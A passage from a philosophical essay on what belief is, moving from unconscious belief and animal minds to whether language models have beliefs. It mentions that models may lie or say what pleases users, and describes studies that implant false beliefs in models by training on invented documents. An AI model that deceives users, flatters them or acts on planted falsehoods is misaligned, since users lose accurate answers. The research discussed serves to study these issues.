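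Crane and Farkas go further and argue that the unconscious does not divide neatly into beliefs and desires. Someone who keeps hiring men over equally good women may believe that women are less able, or may just feel more comfortable with men. The same could be true of the professor who underrates some of her students. Often one explanation is better, and the difference matters in practice because evidence might change the belief but probably not the preference. In other cases, they think, nothing in the person's dispositions settles whether what drives her behaviour is a belief, a preference or something in between.

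Crane and Farkas conclude that there is no sharp distinction between finding out what one believes and making up one's mind. Sally knows that dairy cows suffer, but she likes cheese and buys milk for her children. After thinking it over, she might conclude that she never really believed it was wrong to buy milk. Or she might conclude that she does believe it is wrong, and become a vegan. They deny that one of these has to be a discovery and the other a decision. They compare the unconscious to a swamp, where pulling something out may change or break it.

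This account relies on a contrast with conscious judgement, which Crane takes to be more definite, largely because we put it into words. Majeed, in *The Relationship Between Conscious and Unconscious Intentionality*, questions the contrast. A chess player planning an attack and a mechanic puzzling over an engine are thinking consciously, but apparently not in words. Even when a sentence runs through someone's head, it may not settle what they think. If Tim thinks "She would never leave me", he could be expressing a belief or a hope, or trying to calm himself down. So if unconscious states are indefinite, conscious ones may often be too.

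Majeed's criticism makes it harder to treat Tim's denial as definite and his anxiety as vague. It does not challenge the claim that we simplify when we attribute an unconscious belief, though some simplifications are better than others. If Tim grows calm when the other man emigrates, and has stopped planning a future with his wife, "he believes that she is unfaithful" describes him well, and his denial does not make it false. If he is only restless in the evenings, "he is afraid that she might be" is closer. On this account, there can be unconscious beliefs, but such a belief need not be a separate item in the mind with its content already fixed.

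This matters for the entailment thesis, the claim that knowing requires believing. Most people in the surveys said that Tim knew his wife was cheating. Defenders of the thesis can agree if Tim is best described as having believed it. But if there is no fact about whether he believed it, they can't say that he definitely knew it, however good his evidence was.

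## Can something without language or consciousness have beliefs?

A dog can't tell us what it believes, whereas Tim can do so about nearly everything except his wife's infidelity, which he won't admit. People still readily say that a dog believes there is food in its bowl, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual reasons for agreeing: dogs and infants resemble human adults in their biology and behaviour, we naturally describe what they do in terms of beliefs and desires, and it is hard to say much that is useful about their minds in any other way.

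These reasons are not conclusive, and Donald Davidson denied that any creature without language has beliefs.

### The wrong tree

In a story Norman Malcolm told in the early 1970s, a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple instead. The dog doesn't see this and stands with his paws on the oak, barking into its branches. We would naturally say that he thinks the cat is up the oak. That explains why he is barking at the wrong tree, and suggests that he will leave if he sees the cat in the maple.

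Davidson asked what exactly the dog believes. The oak may also be the oldest tree in the garden, but it seems wrong to say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oldest tree. It is not even obvious that the dog thinks of the oak as a tree, if that requires knowing that trees have roots and need water. Davidson held that a belief has definite content only as part of a rich network of other beliefs, and that a dog has no such network.

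The Stanford Encyclopedia reports one argument that dogs can have beliefs about trees. Dogs know a good deal about trees, such as how they smell and how to mark territory with them, and people have beliefs about things they know much less about. For example, someone who never studied chemistry may believe that boron is an element and know almost nothing else about it.

We also often describe a belief in words that the believer would not use. Davy, a preschooler, finds his new teacher too strict. His mother can say that he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict, although he doesn't know that she is Mexican. His mother is saying whom his belief is about, not how he thinks of her. Similarly, we can say *of* the oak that the dog thinks the cat is up it. We may never find words that exactly match the dog's way of thinking, but that doesn't show that the dog lacks the belief. This fits the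 view defended in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* that animals can have thoughts, though only simple ones.

### Davidson's argument from error

Davidson put more weight on another argument:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it can grasp that it might be mistaken.
2. It can grasp this only if it has the concept of belief.
3. It can have the concept of belief only if it can interpret what others say, which requires language.
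4. Therefore, a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson supported the first step with an example about surprise. If a woman believes there is a coin in her pocket and then finds the pocket empty, she is surprised. He thought her surprise involves more than being startled, because she realises that her belief was false.

Murphy's teaching notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate the idea with a male wasp that tries to mate with an orchid resembling a female wasp. A man who mistook a plant for a woman could have a false belief about it, but Murphy thinks the wasp has no belief and "just does what it does". The dog is not much like this wasp, because he wants the cat, and so barking up the oak fails by his own standards as well as ours.

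Monkeys can react dramatically to their mistakes. In the 1920s the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him put a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce, which they like less. When one monkey found the lettuce, she would leave it and search around the cup, and she sometimes shrieked at the people watching.

She had acted on outdated information and was disturbed by what she found. Davidson could say that she noticed only that the banana was missing, and not that she had been *wrong*, which would be a thought about herself. The two thoughts do differ, but it is not clear why believing should require the second. She can correct a mistake just by replacing the old belief with a new one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, nobody needs the concept of a bad temper in order to have one. The comparison is imperfect, because a temper can't be true or false,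 but Davidson still has to explain why only a creature that can think about truth can have a state that is true or false.

The second step seems more plausible. Someone who understands that she might be mistaken seems to understand that she might have a false belief, though perhaps she has only a rougher idea of things going wrong.

In the third step, Davidson claims that a creature living alone could never get the idea of having made a mistake. Murphy explains this with monkeys that scream when they see a lion and learn to climb a tree when another monkey screams. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. Another monkey, which sees both the lion and the wrong reaction, could notice the error. A monkey living alone could make the same error and suffer for it, but no other monkey would be there to notice. Even if Davidson is right, this seems to show that a creature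 needs company, not that it needs language, since these monkeys have only screams.

### What two-year-olds expect

The third step would be hard to defend if a creature without language could recognise that someone else has a false belief. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra tested this in 2007 with 25-month-old children, who have some language but not much. In their film, a woman watched a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes, and then turned away. The puppet took the ball out and left with it. When the woman turned back, an eye-tracker recorded where the children looked, as a sign of which box they expected her to reach for. Of the 20 children, 17 looked first towards the box where she would wrongly think the ball was. If they had looked at random, the chance of at least 17 doing so would have been about 1 in 800.

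Other laboratories had trouble repeating this result. In 2021, a team that included Southgate and Csibra reported on 160 children of about the same age, tested in two laboratories with the original films. Only about half looked towards the right place, even when the woman had no false belief and the children just had to predict what she would do. So the films don't reliably get two-year-olds to predict what she will do, and neither the original result nor the failure to repeat it is now good evidence about whether they understand false beliefs.

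Doubts about the experiments with younger children help Davidson less than one might expect. In the usual spoken tests, children do not recognise that beliefs can be false until they are at least three, long after they have begun to talk. If only the spoken tests are reliable, then by Davidson's standard a talkative child who has just turned three has no beliefs. It is much more plausible that she has beliefs but doesn't yet understand what a belief is.

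Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that "concept of belief" is ambiguous in Davidson's argument. If having the concept means understanding that people can have false beliefs, it is hard to accept that every believer has it. If it means only having some sense that the world is independent of oneself, it is more plausible that every believer has it, but much less plausible that it requires language. Roskies argues that the premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning partway through, which makes the argument invalid.

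Davidson's interpretationism doesn't exclude animals either. He would not have denied that a person who stayed silent had beliefs, and a dog's behaviour also makes sense given what the dog wants and where it last saw the cat. Language is the best evidence we have of what someone believes, but lacking language doesn't show that an animal lacks beliefs. Roskies compares this to Lyme disease, where a rash can be evidence of the disease but some patients never get one.

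### Must a believer be able to report its beliefs?

Someone who grants that dogs have beliefs might still think that people must be able to say what they believe. Marcus, in *Replies to Leite, Shaw, and Campbell*, defends a claim of this sort, that the beliefs we typically ascribe to normal adults are inseparable from their knowledge that they have them. Anyone who thinks that Tim believes his wife is unfaithful without knowing that he does will reject this. But the claim is about adult humans, so it doesn't rule out another kind of belief in dogs.

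When people can't report what they believe, the problem is often just with speech. Someone who can't speak after a stroke may still go to the right cupboard for the tea. When people can speak, how far we should trust their reports depends on what we ask.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which pair was the best quality.

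| Position | Far left | Second | Third | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who chose it | 12% | 17% | 31% | 40% |

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in seventy experiments. When the experimenters asked people for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When they asked directly whether position had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

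The shoppers' explanations were fluent and apparently wrong. (They may have examined the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer the last pair they handled, rather than reacting to position itself.) But the experimenters asked them *why* they chose as they did, not what they believed. Suppose a woman says she chose the pair on the right because it is the softest. She is wrong about the stockings, and probably about why she chose them, but she may still be right that she *believes* they are the softest. The experiment did not test this. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know more than observers do about their own feelings and plans.

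The study does give us a reason not to be impressed by fluency alone. People can evidently explain a choice using general ideas about why anyone would prefer one pair of stockings to another. Some shoppers may even have formed the belief about softness while answering. Their reports of that belief would then be true, but the belief would not explain their choice.

### Do only conscious beings believe?

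Dogs and infants are presumably conscious, and some philosophers think belief requires consciousness. Their position allows for unconscious beliefs. On this view, a sleeping surgeon can still believe things because she is capable of conscious experience, but something that never has experiences cannot believe anything.

One argument that belief requires consciousness starts from the fact that beliefs are about things. Ink on a page seems to be about something only because people read it that way. Perhaps the same is true of every state of a creature without experience, and only experience can make a state be about something in its own right. Searle's connection principle relies on a related idea.

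Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, deny that content depends on experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one way content might arise without it. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north tends downwards, so the magnets guide these bacteria away from surface water, which has too much oxygen for them. On Fred Dretske's account, the magnets represent the direction of safer water because their function is to indicate it, whether or not anyone reads them. Dretske doesn't credit the bacteria with beliefs, because he thinks a believer needs many such systems working together to guide its behaviour, and must have acquired them partly by learning. A critic can ask whether the magnets represent north, down or a lack of oxygen, but it is not obvious how experience would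 settle such a question either.

Declan Smithies gave a different argument in 2012. He accepts that unconscious states can have content, but thinks that beliefs must also be open to rational assessment, and that only a creature capable of consciousness can be rational or irrational. Blindsight gives this view some appeal. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when pressed to guess what is there, they do much better than chance. They rarely use this information unprompted, and it would be unfair to call them unreasonable for ignoring it.

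A functionalist can reply that the information isn't a belief because it is cut off from the patient's reasoning and plans, not because he doesn't experience it. This seems right, since if he could use the information as freely as everything else he knows, we would probably say that he believed it. But he would then presumably have conscious thoughts about it, so blindsight doesn't show whether a being with no experiences at all could have beliefs. Philosophers call such a being that behaves exactly as a person would a "zombie". A functionalist will say that a zombie believes whatever its human twin does, and many people find this hard to accept.

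### Superficialism and belief*

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2026), takes a position between these two. A *superficialist* about some property thinks that readily observed facts settle whether a thing has it. A superficialist about cats, for instance, might hold that a robot is a cat if it looks and acts enough like one. Superficialists about belief may disagree about which facts count as superficial. A behaviourist counts only what someone does and would do, while Schwitzgebel counts everything in his dispositional stereotypes, including conscious experiences. He excludes how someone's brain works and the fine detail of how she processes information.

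He defends this by asking why we care what people believe. Suppose Trina and Jordan both think plaid dungarees are hideous. Each would refuse to wear them, recoil at seeing them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. If we then discovered that the underlying workings of Jordan's mind were completely different from Trina's, we could say that Trina "believes" they are hideous while Jordan only "schmelieves" it. But anyone choosing a birthday present for either of them would want a word for what the two have in common, and Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" is already the best word for it.

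Schwitzgebel also includes experience in his account because we want to know what a friend privately thinks of our dungarees, not just what she will say about them. If she criticised them but felt a secret delight whenever she saw them, we would hesitate to say that she believed they were hideous. He concludes that a being with no experiences could be at best an in-between case of a believer. The example gives this conclusion only limited support, because the friend's delight is evidence against the belief, and a being that feels nothing provides no such evidence. Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree about zombies, and has no strong objection to someone who defends a purely behavioural account on practical grounds.

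It may be a long time before anyone can tell whether a sophisticated robot is conscious, but people will want to describe what it is going to do. For this purpose he introduces *belief\** (pronounced "belief-star"), which is belief without any commitment to consciousness. A system that communicates in text has the belief* that p if, roughly, it

- consistently says that p when someone asks;
- often relies on p when it is relevant to something else;
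- rarely denies p, claims not to know it, or denies what plainly follows from it;
- commonly draws obvious conclusions from p and its other beliefs*, when they matter to what it is about to say; and
- goes on doing all this unless it gets new evidence against p.

The conditions are deliberately vague, like those for being an extravert. A robot can also show a belief* in how it moves. Suppose a nursing robot left a patient's pills in a drawer yesterday, and someone has since moved them. The robot rolls to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has taken them. We would explain this much as we explained the dog's barking, by saying the robot thought the pills were still there. Schwitzgebel predicts people will soon drop the asterisk, and "belief" will gradually come to mean belief*.

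### Are surface beliefs real?

Krzysztof Posłajko, a philosopher who also ties the use of "belief" to surface patterns, calls his view anti-realist. He accepts that people have beliefs and that it is often true to say so. But he denies that believers in a given proposition form a natural category, one whose members share many further features. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, his reply to critics, he compares beliefs with heads of state. Heads of state exist, but some are near-dictators and others only perform ceremonies, so we can't discover much about them in general. Predators, by contrast, seem to have more in common than hunting.

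Posłajko also thinks that most people are partly mistaken about belief. When we say that Sydney went to the fridge *because* she believed there was beer in it, we take her belief to be a stored inner state that caused her to go, and he doubts that any such state exists. Schwitzgebel replies that the word "because" is no evidence that we think of belief this way, since we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile. He thinks that the everyday idea of belief is partly about inner causes and partly about patterns, and that the patterns are enough to make beliefs real. Posłajko grants that "because" can be read in other ways, but considers the causal reading simpler.

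The philosophers here seem to mostly agree about what goes on in anyone's mind. They disagree about what most people mean by "belief", which is partly a question for research, and about how much a category must explain before we call it real. Schwitzgebel requires a category to explain less, and counts even untidy everyday categories as real enough.

They disagree more substantially about robots. Posłajko thinks that beliefs have no hidden essence, but he still wants to be able to say that something only *seems* to believe. As a superficialist, he can't say this by pointing to a machine's inner workings, so he suggests looking at more of its surface features. He imagines a robot that is a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner. It answers questions, argues for its answers and uses its information to reach goals that someone else has set, but it has no motives or plans of its own.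 Posłajko doubts that this is enough for belief.

Posłajko presents this as a higher standard than Schwitzgebel's, but the two are partly talking about different things. Schwitzgebel proposes the lower standard only for belief*. For belief itself he requires consciousness, which Posłajko does not mention among his conditions. Malcolm's dog does strikingly well by comparison, because although it can't speak, nobody had to give it the goal of catching the cat.

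### Does it matter which word we use?

If we only want to know which drawer the nursing robot will open, it makes no difference whether we say it believes or believes* the pills are there. The choice of word may matter more when we decide how to treat the robot. Someone who hears that a robot "believes" she is angry may assume that her anger bothers it. Schwitzgebel notes that if "belief" loses its connection with consciousness, we will need other words to ask whether the robot is conscious. Posłajko thinks we should also ask whether extending the word to robots would serve our social and moral aims, not just whether we could get used to it.

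The choice also affects the thesis that knowing requires believing. People readily say that a robot "knows" where the pills are, or that a dog knows where its bowl is. If we accept this but reserve "believe" for creatures that can speak, or for conscious ones, we will find many counterexamples. But they would show only that we had used "know" loosely and "believe" strictly. If the robot merely knows* where the pills are, we should ask whether it also believes* that they are there, and by the conditions for belief* it probably does.

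## Does a language model behave as if it had beliefs?

A robot that rolls to the wrong drawer shows where it seems to think the pills are. A language model mostly produces text, so an interpretationist or a dispositionalist has to ask whether its answers and recommendations fit together as a believer's would. If a model estimated a patient's risk of kidney disease at 60% and then advised against a cheap test on the grounds that she was almost certainly healthy, it would be hard to say what it believed about her.

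According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots literally answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. But people also say that a cash machine tells them their balance, and few conclude that the machine has beliefs. Passing a test that models could have failed would be more convincing evidence that they have beliefs.

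### Predicting one answer from another

Smolin and Wilder designed a test of this kind. A doctor who thinks that a patient is probably ill will show it in many ways, such as the odds she gives, the tests she orders and the bets she would take. Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, could similarly stand for a model's degree of belief and predict what it would say in response to many different prompts. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

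- **Medicine.** Does this patient have chronic kidney disease, given her age, salt intake and so on?
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. Is a particular player one, given what another player has seen so far?
- **Social science.** Which of two groups in an experiment had the higher average result?

They gave each model 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the thirteen stated four decision problems in three different ways. For example, each of these implies that the model should say yes if the probability of disease is at least 20%:

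- Screen the patient if the probability is at least 20%.
- Missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy patient.
- A bet wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β·logit(z),

where a = 1 means "yes" and logit(z) is the natural logarithm of the odds, z/(1 − z). The number α captures how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and β captures how sharply its answer depends on z. Suppose that z = 0.6, α = 0 and β = 2.

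1. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41.
2. The right-hand side is 0 + 2 × 0.41, or about 0.81.
3. The probability of a yes is 1/(1 + e^(−0.81)), or about 0.69.

With these values, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is 0.5. If it followed an instruction to act at 20%, that point would move to z = 0.2. With β still at 2, α would then be about 2.77, and the chance of a yes at z = 0.6 would rise to 97%.

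Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes a yes answer more likely. Without a restriction like this, the test would be worthless, because a single number with enough decimal places could encode any set of answers. Davidson's principle of charity places a similar restriction on an interpreter.

They then estimated z in new cases from some of a model's answers and used that estimate to predict the rest. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. The predictions also explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the withheld answers. They were much worse for weak models, whose answers depended only loosely on z. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference to the predictions, which suggests that one was enough.

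Smolin and Wilder also fitted the formula to two of the three ways of stating a decision and tested it on the third, and did the same with the three domains. For strong models, the formula still ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation, though it explained less when they predicted decisions about Werewolf from a model's probability estimates after fitting it to the other two domains. It lost much more accuracy for weak models. Weak models also tended to need a higher z to accept a bet than to take an equivalent decision, an inconsistency that was largely absent in the strongest models.

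Smolin and Wilder claim only that attributing beliefs helps us predict what capable models will do, and they say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. A web page that calculates a patient's risk from her age and weight, then compares it with whatever threshold the doctor enters, would pass the medical part of the test perfectly, but nobody thinks the web page believes that she is ill.

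An interpretationist can reply that the web page is like a thermostat, because we can describe what it does just as easily without mentioning beliefs. Nobody has such a simple description of a system that reads ordinary English and does all three tasks. This is a good reply for someone who already thinks beliefs are patterns in behaviour, but it won't persuade someone who thinks belief requires consciousness or a particular kind of inner state.

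The test also covers only a small part of the pattern that a dispositionalist associates with belief. Each prompt supplied the relevant facts and asked for one decision about a yes-or-no matter. We also expect a believer to bring up what she believes when it is relevant to some other task, and to stand by it when someone challenges her without giving a good reason.

Keeling and Street, as reported by Millière and Buckner, raise a further worry about measuring degrees of belief. They argue that a model's stated confidence is unreliable because models choose their words partly at random, and that the consistency of that confidence over many trials depends on how much randomness the user allows. Smolin and Wilder partly address this worry by treating each answer as an imperfect sign of z. But they used only one randomness setting. A lower setting would probably make the decisions more uniform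 and so increase β, though z might stay the same.

### Are models too unstable to have beliefs?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world. But they think beliefs must also guide action in a reasonably stable way, and that the evidence for this in language models is inconclusive.

They do not think it is a serious obstacle that models mainly produce text. Some models control robotic arms, and a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs. Programming agents, which are models that can edit files and run software, provide better evidence than conversation. These agents divide a large task into steps, write code, test it and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent thought the fault was in one file and then discovered that it was in another.

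Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications. The user sets the agent's goals, the agent usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its trained tendencies may be shallow and easy to change with a prompt. The first two seem to count more against agents having lasting desires than against their having beliefs. A soldier who gets his objective from someone else still has his own beliefs about the terrain, and a man who forgets everything overnight can believe during the afternoon that it is raining.

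The third complication is more serious. If a slight change in wording leads a model to give a different answer, it is hard to say which answer it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies:

- Each session produces a separate agent. The model that is playing chess today has no interest in the poem it wrote yesterday, but we can still explain its moves by what it now believes and wants.
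- The model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes.

The first reply helps only if answers are stable within a session. The second needs independent evidence, because almost anything a chatbot produces could be an attempt to please someone. If the hypothesis fits every answer, it doesn't help us predict any of them. Smolin and Wilder give some reason to think that answers are becoming more stable as models improve, but they varied only how a decision was presented and did not have a user insist that the model was wrong.

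### Teaching a model something false

Other researchers have tried to give a model a new belief and see how widely it affects the model's answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion adjustable weights. Some were plausible, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square).

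They compared three methods: stating the claim as persuasively as they could in the prompt, editing the parts of the network that seemed to store the relevant facts, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues tested a model trained on the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked it about cakes directly, and also asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment (hotter ovens wear out sooner). They then challenged the model by telling it that its recent training had included a falsehood, asking it to find the mistake in a text that repeated the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim for four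 turns.

| How they introduced the claim | Does the model use it in related tasks? | Does the model keep it when challenged? |
|---|---|---|
| Stating it in the prompt | Usually, but less often if it is absurd | Often not |
| Editing parts of the network | Often not | Often not |
| Further training on documents | Usually, but less often if it is absurd | Usually, unless it is absurd |

These tests correspond closely to Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\*. A model that had only read the claim in its prompt did fairly well on the conditions about using it, but often failed the one about keeping it. It is a little like Karen, the physics student who marks "the earth goes round the sun" as true in her exam and rejects it afterwards. Models given further training did much better, and some even tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the invented documents.

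The results for the gravity claim were more mixed. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would presumably call this an in-between case, like Ellen and her rule about Spanish nouns.

The model could have learned the pattern piece by piece, because the invented documents described some consequences of each claim. But writing software for an oven is not much like reading news articles about cakes. People also learn many of the consequences of what they believe from books, and for a dispositionalist, how someone acquired her dispositions doesn't affect whether she believes.

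She should mind if the training changed the model's behaviour only in the situations the researchers test. This has become a practical problem. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, each time putting the relevant claim in a labelled part of the prompt. They then put new false claims in the same place. Their "belief rate" is the share of answers in which the model acts on the claim without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. But when a user pushed back, the model gave up the claim more readily than a model trained on that claim alone.

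Sutradhar and Roger next rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate further, but they warn that it also made the rate harder to trust, and they hold that behaviour alone cannot prove that a model believes something. Whether a dispositionalist should agree depends on what "behaviour" covers. If the model would act on the claim in every relevant situation, many dispositionalists would say that it believes the claim, or at least believes\* it. But researchers can observe only a sample of situations, and after such training the model's behaviour in that sample may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, a candidate coached on ten interview questions may answer those ten well without believing anything she says.

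### Is the model only playing a part?

Perhaps even a consistent model is like an actor who never stops playing a role. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested treating chatbots as playing roles, so that we could describe them in terms of beliefs and desires without mistaking them for people. They offered this as a useful way of thinking and were cautious about whether models have any mental states. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) considers the stronger view that models *merely* play roles and have no beliefs.

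The stronger view makes good sense of some of the odder things chatbots say. The AI company Anthropic once had its model Claude run a small shop in its offices. Claude told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although it had no body. It is more plausible that Claude was producing what a human shopkeeper might say than that it believed it owned a blazer.

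Shevlin's main objection, which Shanahan and colleagues also recognise, is that a role usually needs an actor. We can predict what an improvised character will do because the actor has real beliefs and intentions, including beliefs about how such a character would behave. If nothing behind the chatbot has beliefs, we need another explanation of why we can predict its behaviour so well by treating it as a believer.

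A defender of the stronger view could compare a language model to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result can make sense even though nobody planned it, and a model might likewise combine fragments of human writing into what looks like the work of a single mind. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but suits current models less well because they keep a fairly steady character while they search the web, take in new information and cooperate with other systems.

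Role-play can explain why a model makes false statements about itself, such as that it owns a blazer, but it is a much weaker explanation of why a model is right about the world. Someone who plays a doctor and keeps giving accurate estimates of her patients' risks must be getting the information from somewhere. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the model *believes* the information, since an encyclopedia is accurate too. But a capable model, unlike an encyclopedia, combines facts and acts on them.

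Shevlin proposes that models have beliefs in a limited sense, and that a state can be more or less like a typical human belief in several respects. Unlike a chess program, models combine information about almost any subject. But they lose much of what they pick up in a conversation when it ends, and they show no sign of the anguish people can feel when they have to give up a cherished belief.

### Do a model's words mean anything?

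We have been assuming that a model which outputs "the patient is probably ill" has said something about the patient. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs, at least implicit ones.
2. Language models do not have these intentions and beliefs.
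3. Therefore, what language models produce has no meaning.

They support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." What she said seems false, even if everyone around her can see the cricket bat and thinks she is talking about it. The best explanation is that she meant the animal.

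Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise by pointing out that a model converts text into numerical codes and learns which codes tend to follow which. The same type of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, and they think a language model cannot detect that its codes stand for words. They add that it uses the same string of numbers for "bat" whether the text is about animals or sport.

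That last claim is true only of the first step. As Millière and Buckner explain, a model starts with a generic string of numbers for each word or part of a word, then repeatedly adjusts it based on the surrounding text. By the later steps, "bat" in a sentence about caves can have quite different numbers from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these numbers still reflect only patterns in text, so they don't show that the model means something different by each "bat".

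They also rely on the fact that models learn by predicting text. But this doesn't show that models can only predict text, any more than natural selection shows that animals can only reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that a system could predict the words of a physics textbook better if it represented some physics. They think a system that reads only text could even form hypotheses about what produced that text, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see.

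Other philosophers reject the first premise. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel in fact proved. If she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, though she knows nothing true about him. She can refer to him because she picked up the name from people who use it for him, and a model picks up its words from such people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that a speaker borrows a name's reference only if they intend to use the name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor.

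Having this intention could require very little, and it is unclear whether a model could have it. Millière and Buckner describe a case that is harder to explain without appealing to intentions. Models can apparently introduce new names, for instance for parts of a picture they have drawn with typed characters, and these names have no history that could give them a meaning. Lederman and Mahowald respond that if attributing intentions to the models best explains what they do, then they have intentions.

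That answer relies on interpretationism, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need not accept it. But their argument gives no independent reason to deny that models have beliefs, because they already assume in the second premise that models lack the relevant intentions and beliefs. Even if their conclusion is true, models could still have beliefs, just as a dog can have beliefs although its barks have no literal meaning.

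### What would the believer be?

Any beliefs here might belong to the trained network, to a single conversation, or to a persona, such as the helpful assistant that training produces or a character that a user asks for. Smolin and Wilder compared the network with the single conversation by "branching" a model's reasoning. They gave two models 30 cases from each domain. For each case, a model wrote five separate passages of reasoning without having to give a number. Smolin and Wilder then asked for a probability five times after each passage, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

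Which passage came first typically accounted for about half of the variation in the network's answers about a case. It should not have mattered if the network had a fixed opinion about each case. In a further test with all 16 prompts, answers that followed the same passage generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different passages, sometimes much better. But answers that followed different passages still predicted one another to some extent.

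Suppose we copied a juror just before she considered her verdict and let five copies deliberate alone. They would all remember the same trial but might reach different verdicts, and we would say that each had her own opinion. It seems natural to treat models the same way. We can attribute to the network what all its conversations have in common, such as that kidneys filter the blood, and to each conversation the view it reaches about a particular patient. Implanted claims can be divided this way too. Further training on documents affects every later conversation, whereas Sutradhar and Roger designed their method to affect only conversations whose prompt contains the claim.

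Goldstein and Levinstein similarly distinguish a network's weights, which stay fixed after training, from its activations, which change as it processes text. They suggest that the weights would hold its dispositional representations and the activations would be its occurrent ones. A network that nobody is using would then resemble a sleeper who believes that 7 + 5 = 12. Unlike the sleeper, though, a network can take part in thousands of conversations at once and reach opposite conclusions in them.

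Another argument, that the network cannot believe anything, starts from Grace Helton's view that a person believes something only if she ought to revise it when she gets strong evidence against it, and that she can't be obliged to do what she is unable to do. The weights do not change in response to what a user says, so on this view they would not hold beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still correct itself within a conversation. If Helton is right, their reply would leave models with occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones. That would be a strange result, since most of what people believe is out of mind at any given moment.

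We can't use the branching test to decide whether to attribute beliefs to personas. A single conversation can contain a debate between a doctor and a quack, so we can't attribute everything in it to one believer. If the quack relied on his theories consistently enough, someone who looks only at patterns in behaviour might say that he believed them. But an actor can also play a character consistently throughout a play, and we deny that he believes what the character says, partly because he would drop the part in an emergency such as a fire in the theatre.

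When Slocum and colleagues challenged their models, the models often abandoned a claim they had only read in the prompt, which suggests that the prompt had given them a role to play. They usually kept a claim they had learned through further training, which is some evidence that the training had changed more than the role they were playing.

This makes it unclear how to describe a network that gives the right baking temperature in its usual role and the wrong one when a prompt asks it to play along. It can get the temperature right, but whether it tends to do so depends on the role. On the capacity-tendency account, it might know the right temperature without fully believing it. A defender of the entailment thesis could answer that its usual role shows what it believes, just as what a person says when she isn't playing a part shows what she believes.

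## Can beliefs be found in a model's internal states?

It is hard to tell what a network believes from its answers alone when it gives the right baking temperature in one role and the wrong one in another. A representationalist can also look inside the network. If believing something is having an inner representation that plays a certain causal role, then what the network believes about cakes depends on what information it has stored and what that information does. Nobody can read the representations in a person's head directly, but researchers who have a copy of a language model can record every number it computes, change some of them, and run it again from exactly the same starting point. Asking the model what it believes is a poor substitute because, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* (2023), models make things up and may even lie.

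### How a probe works

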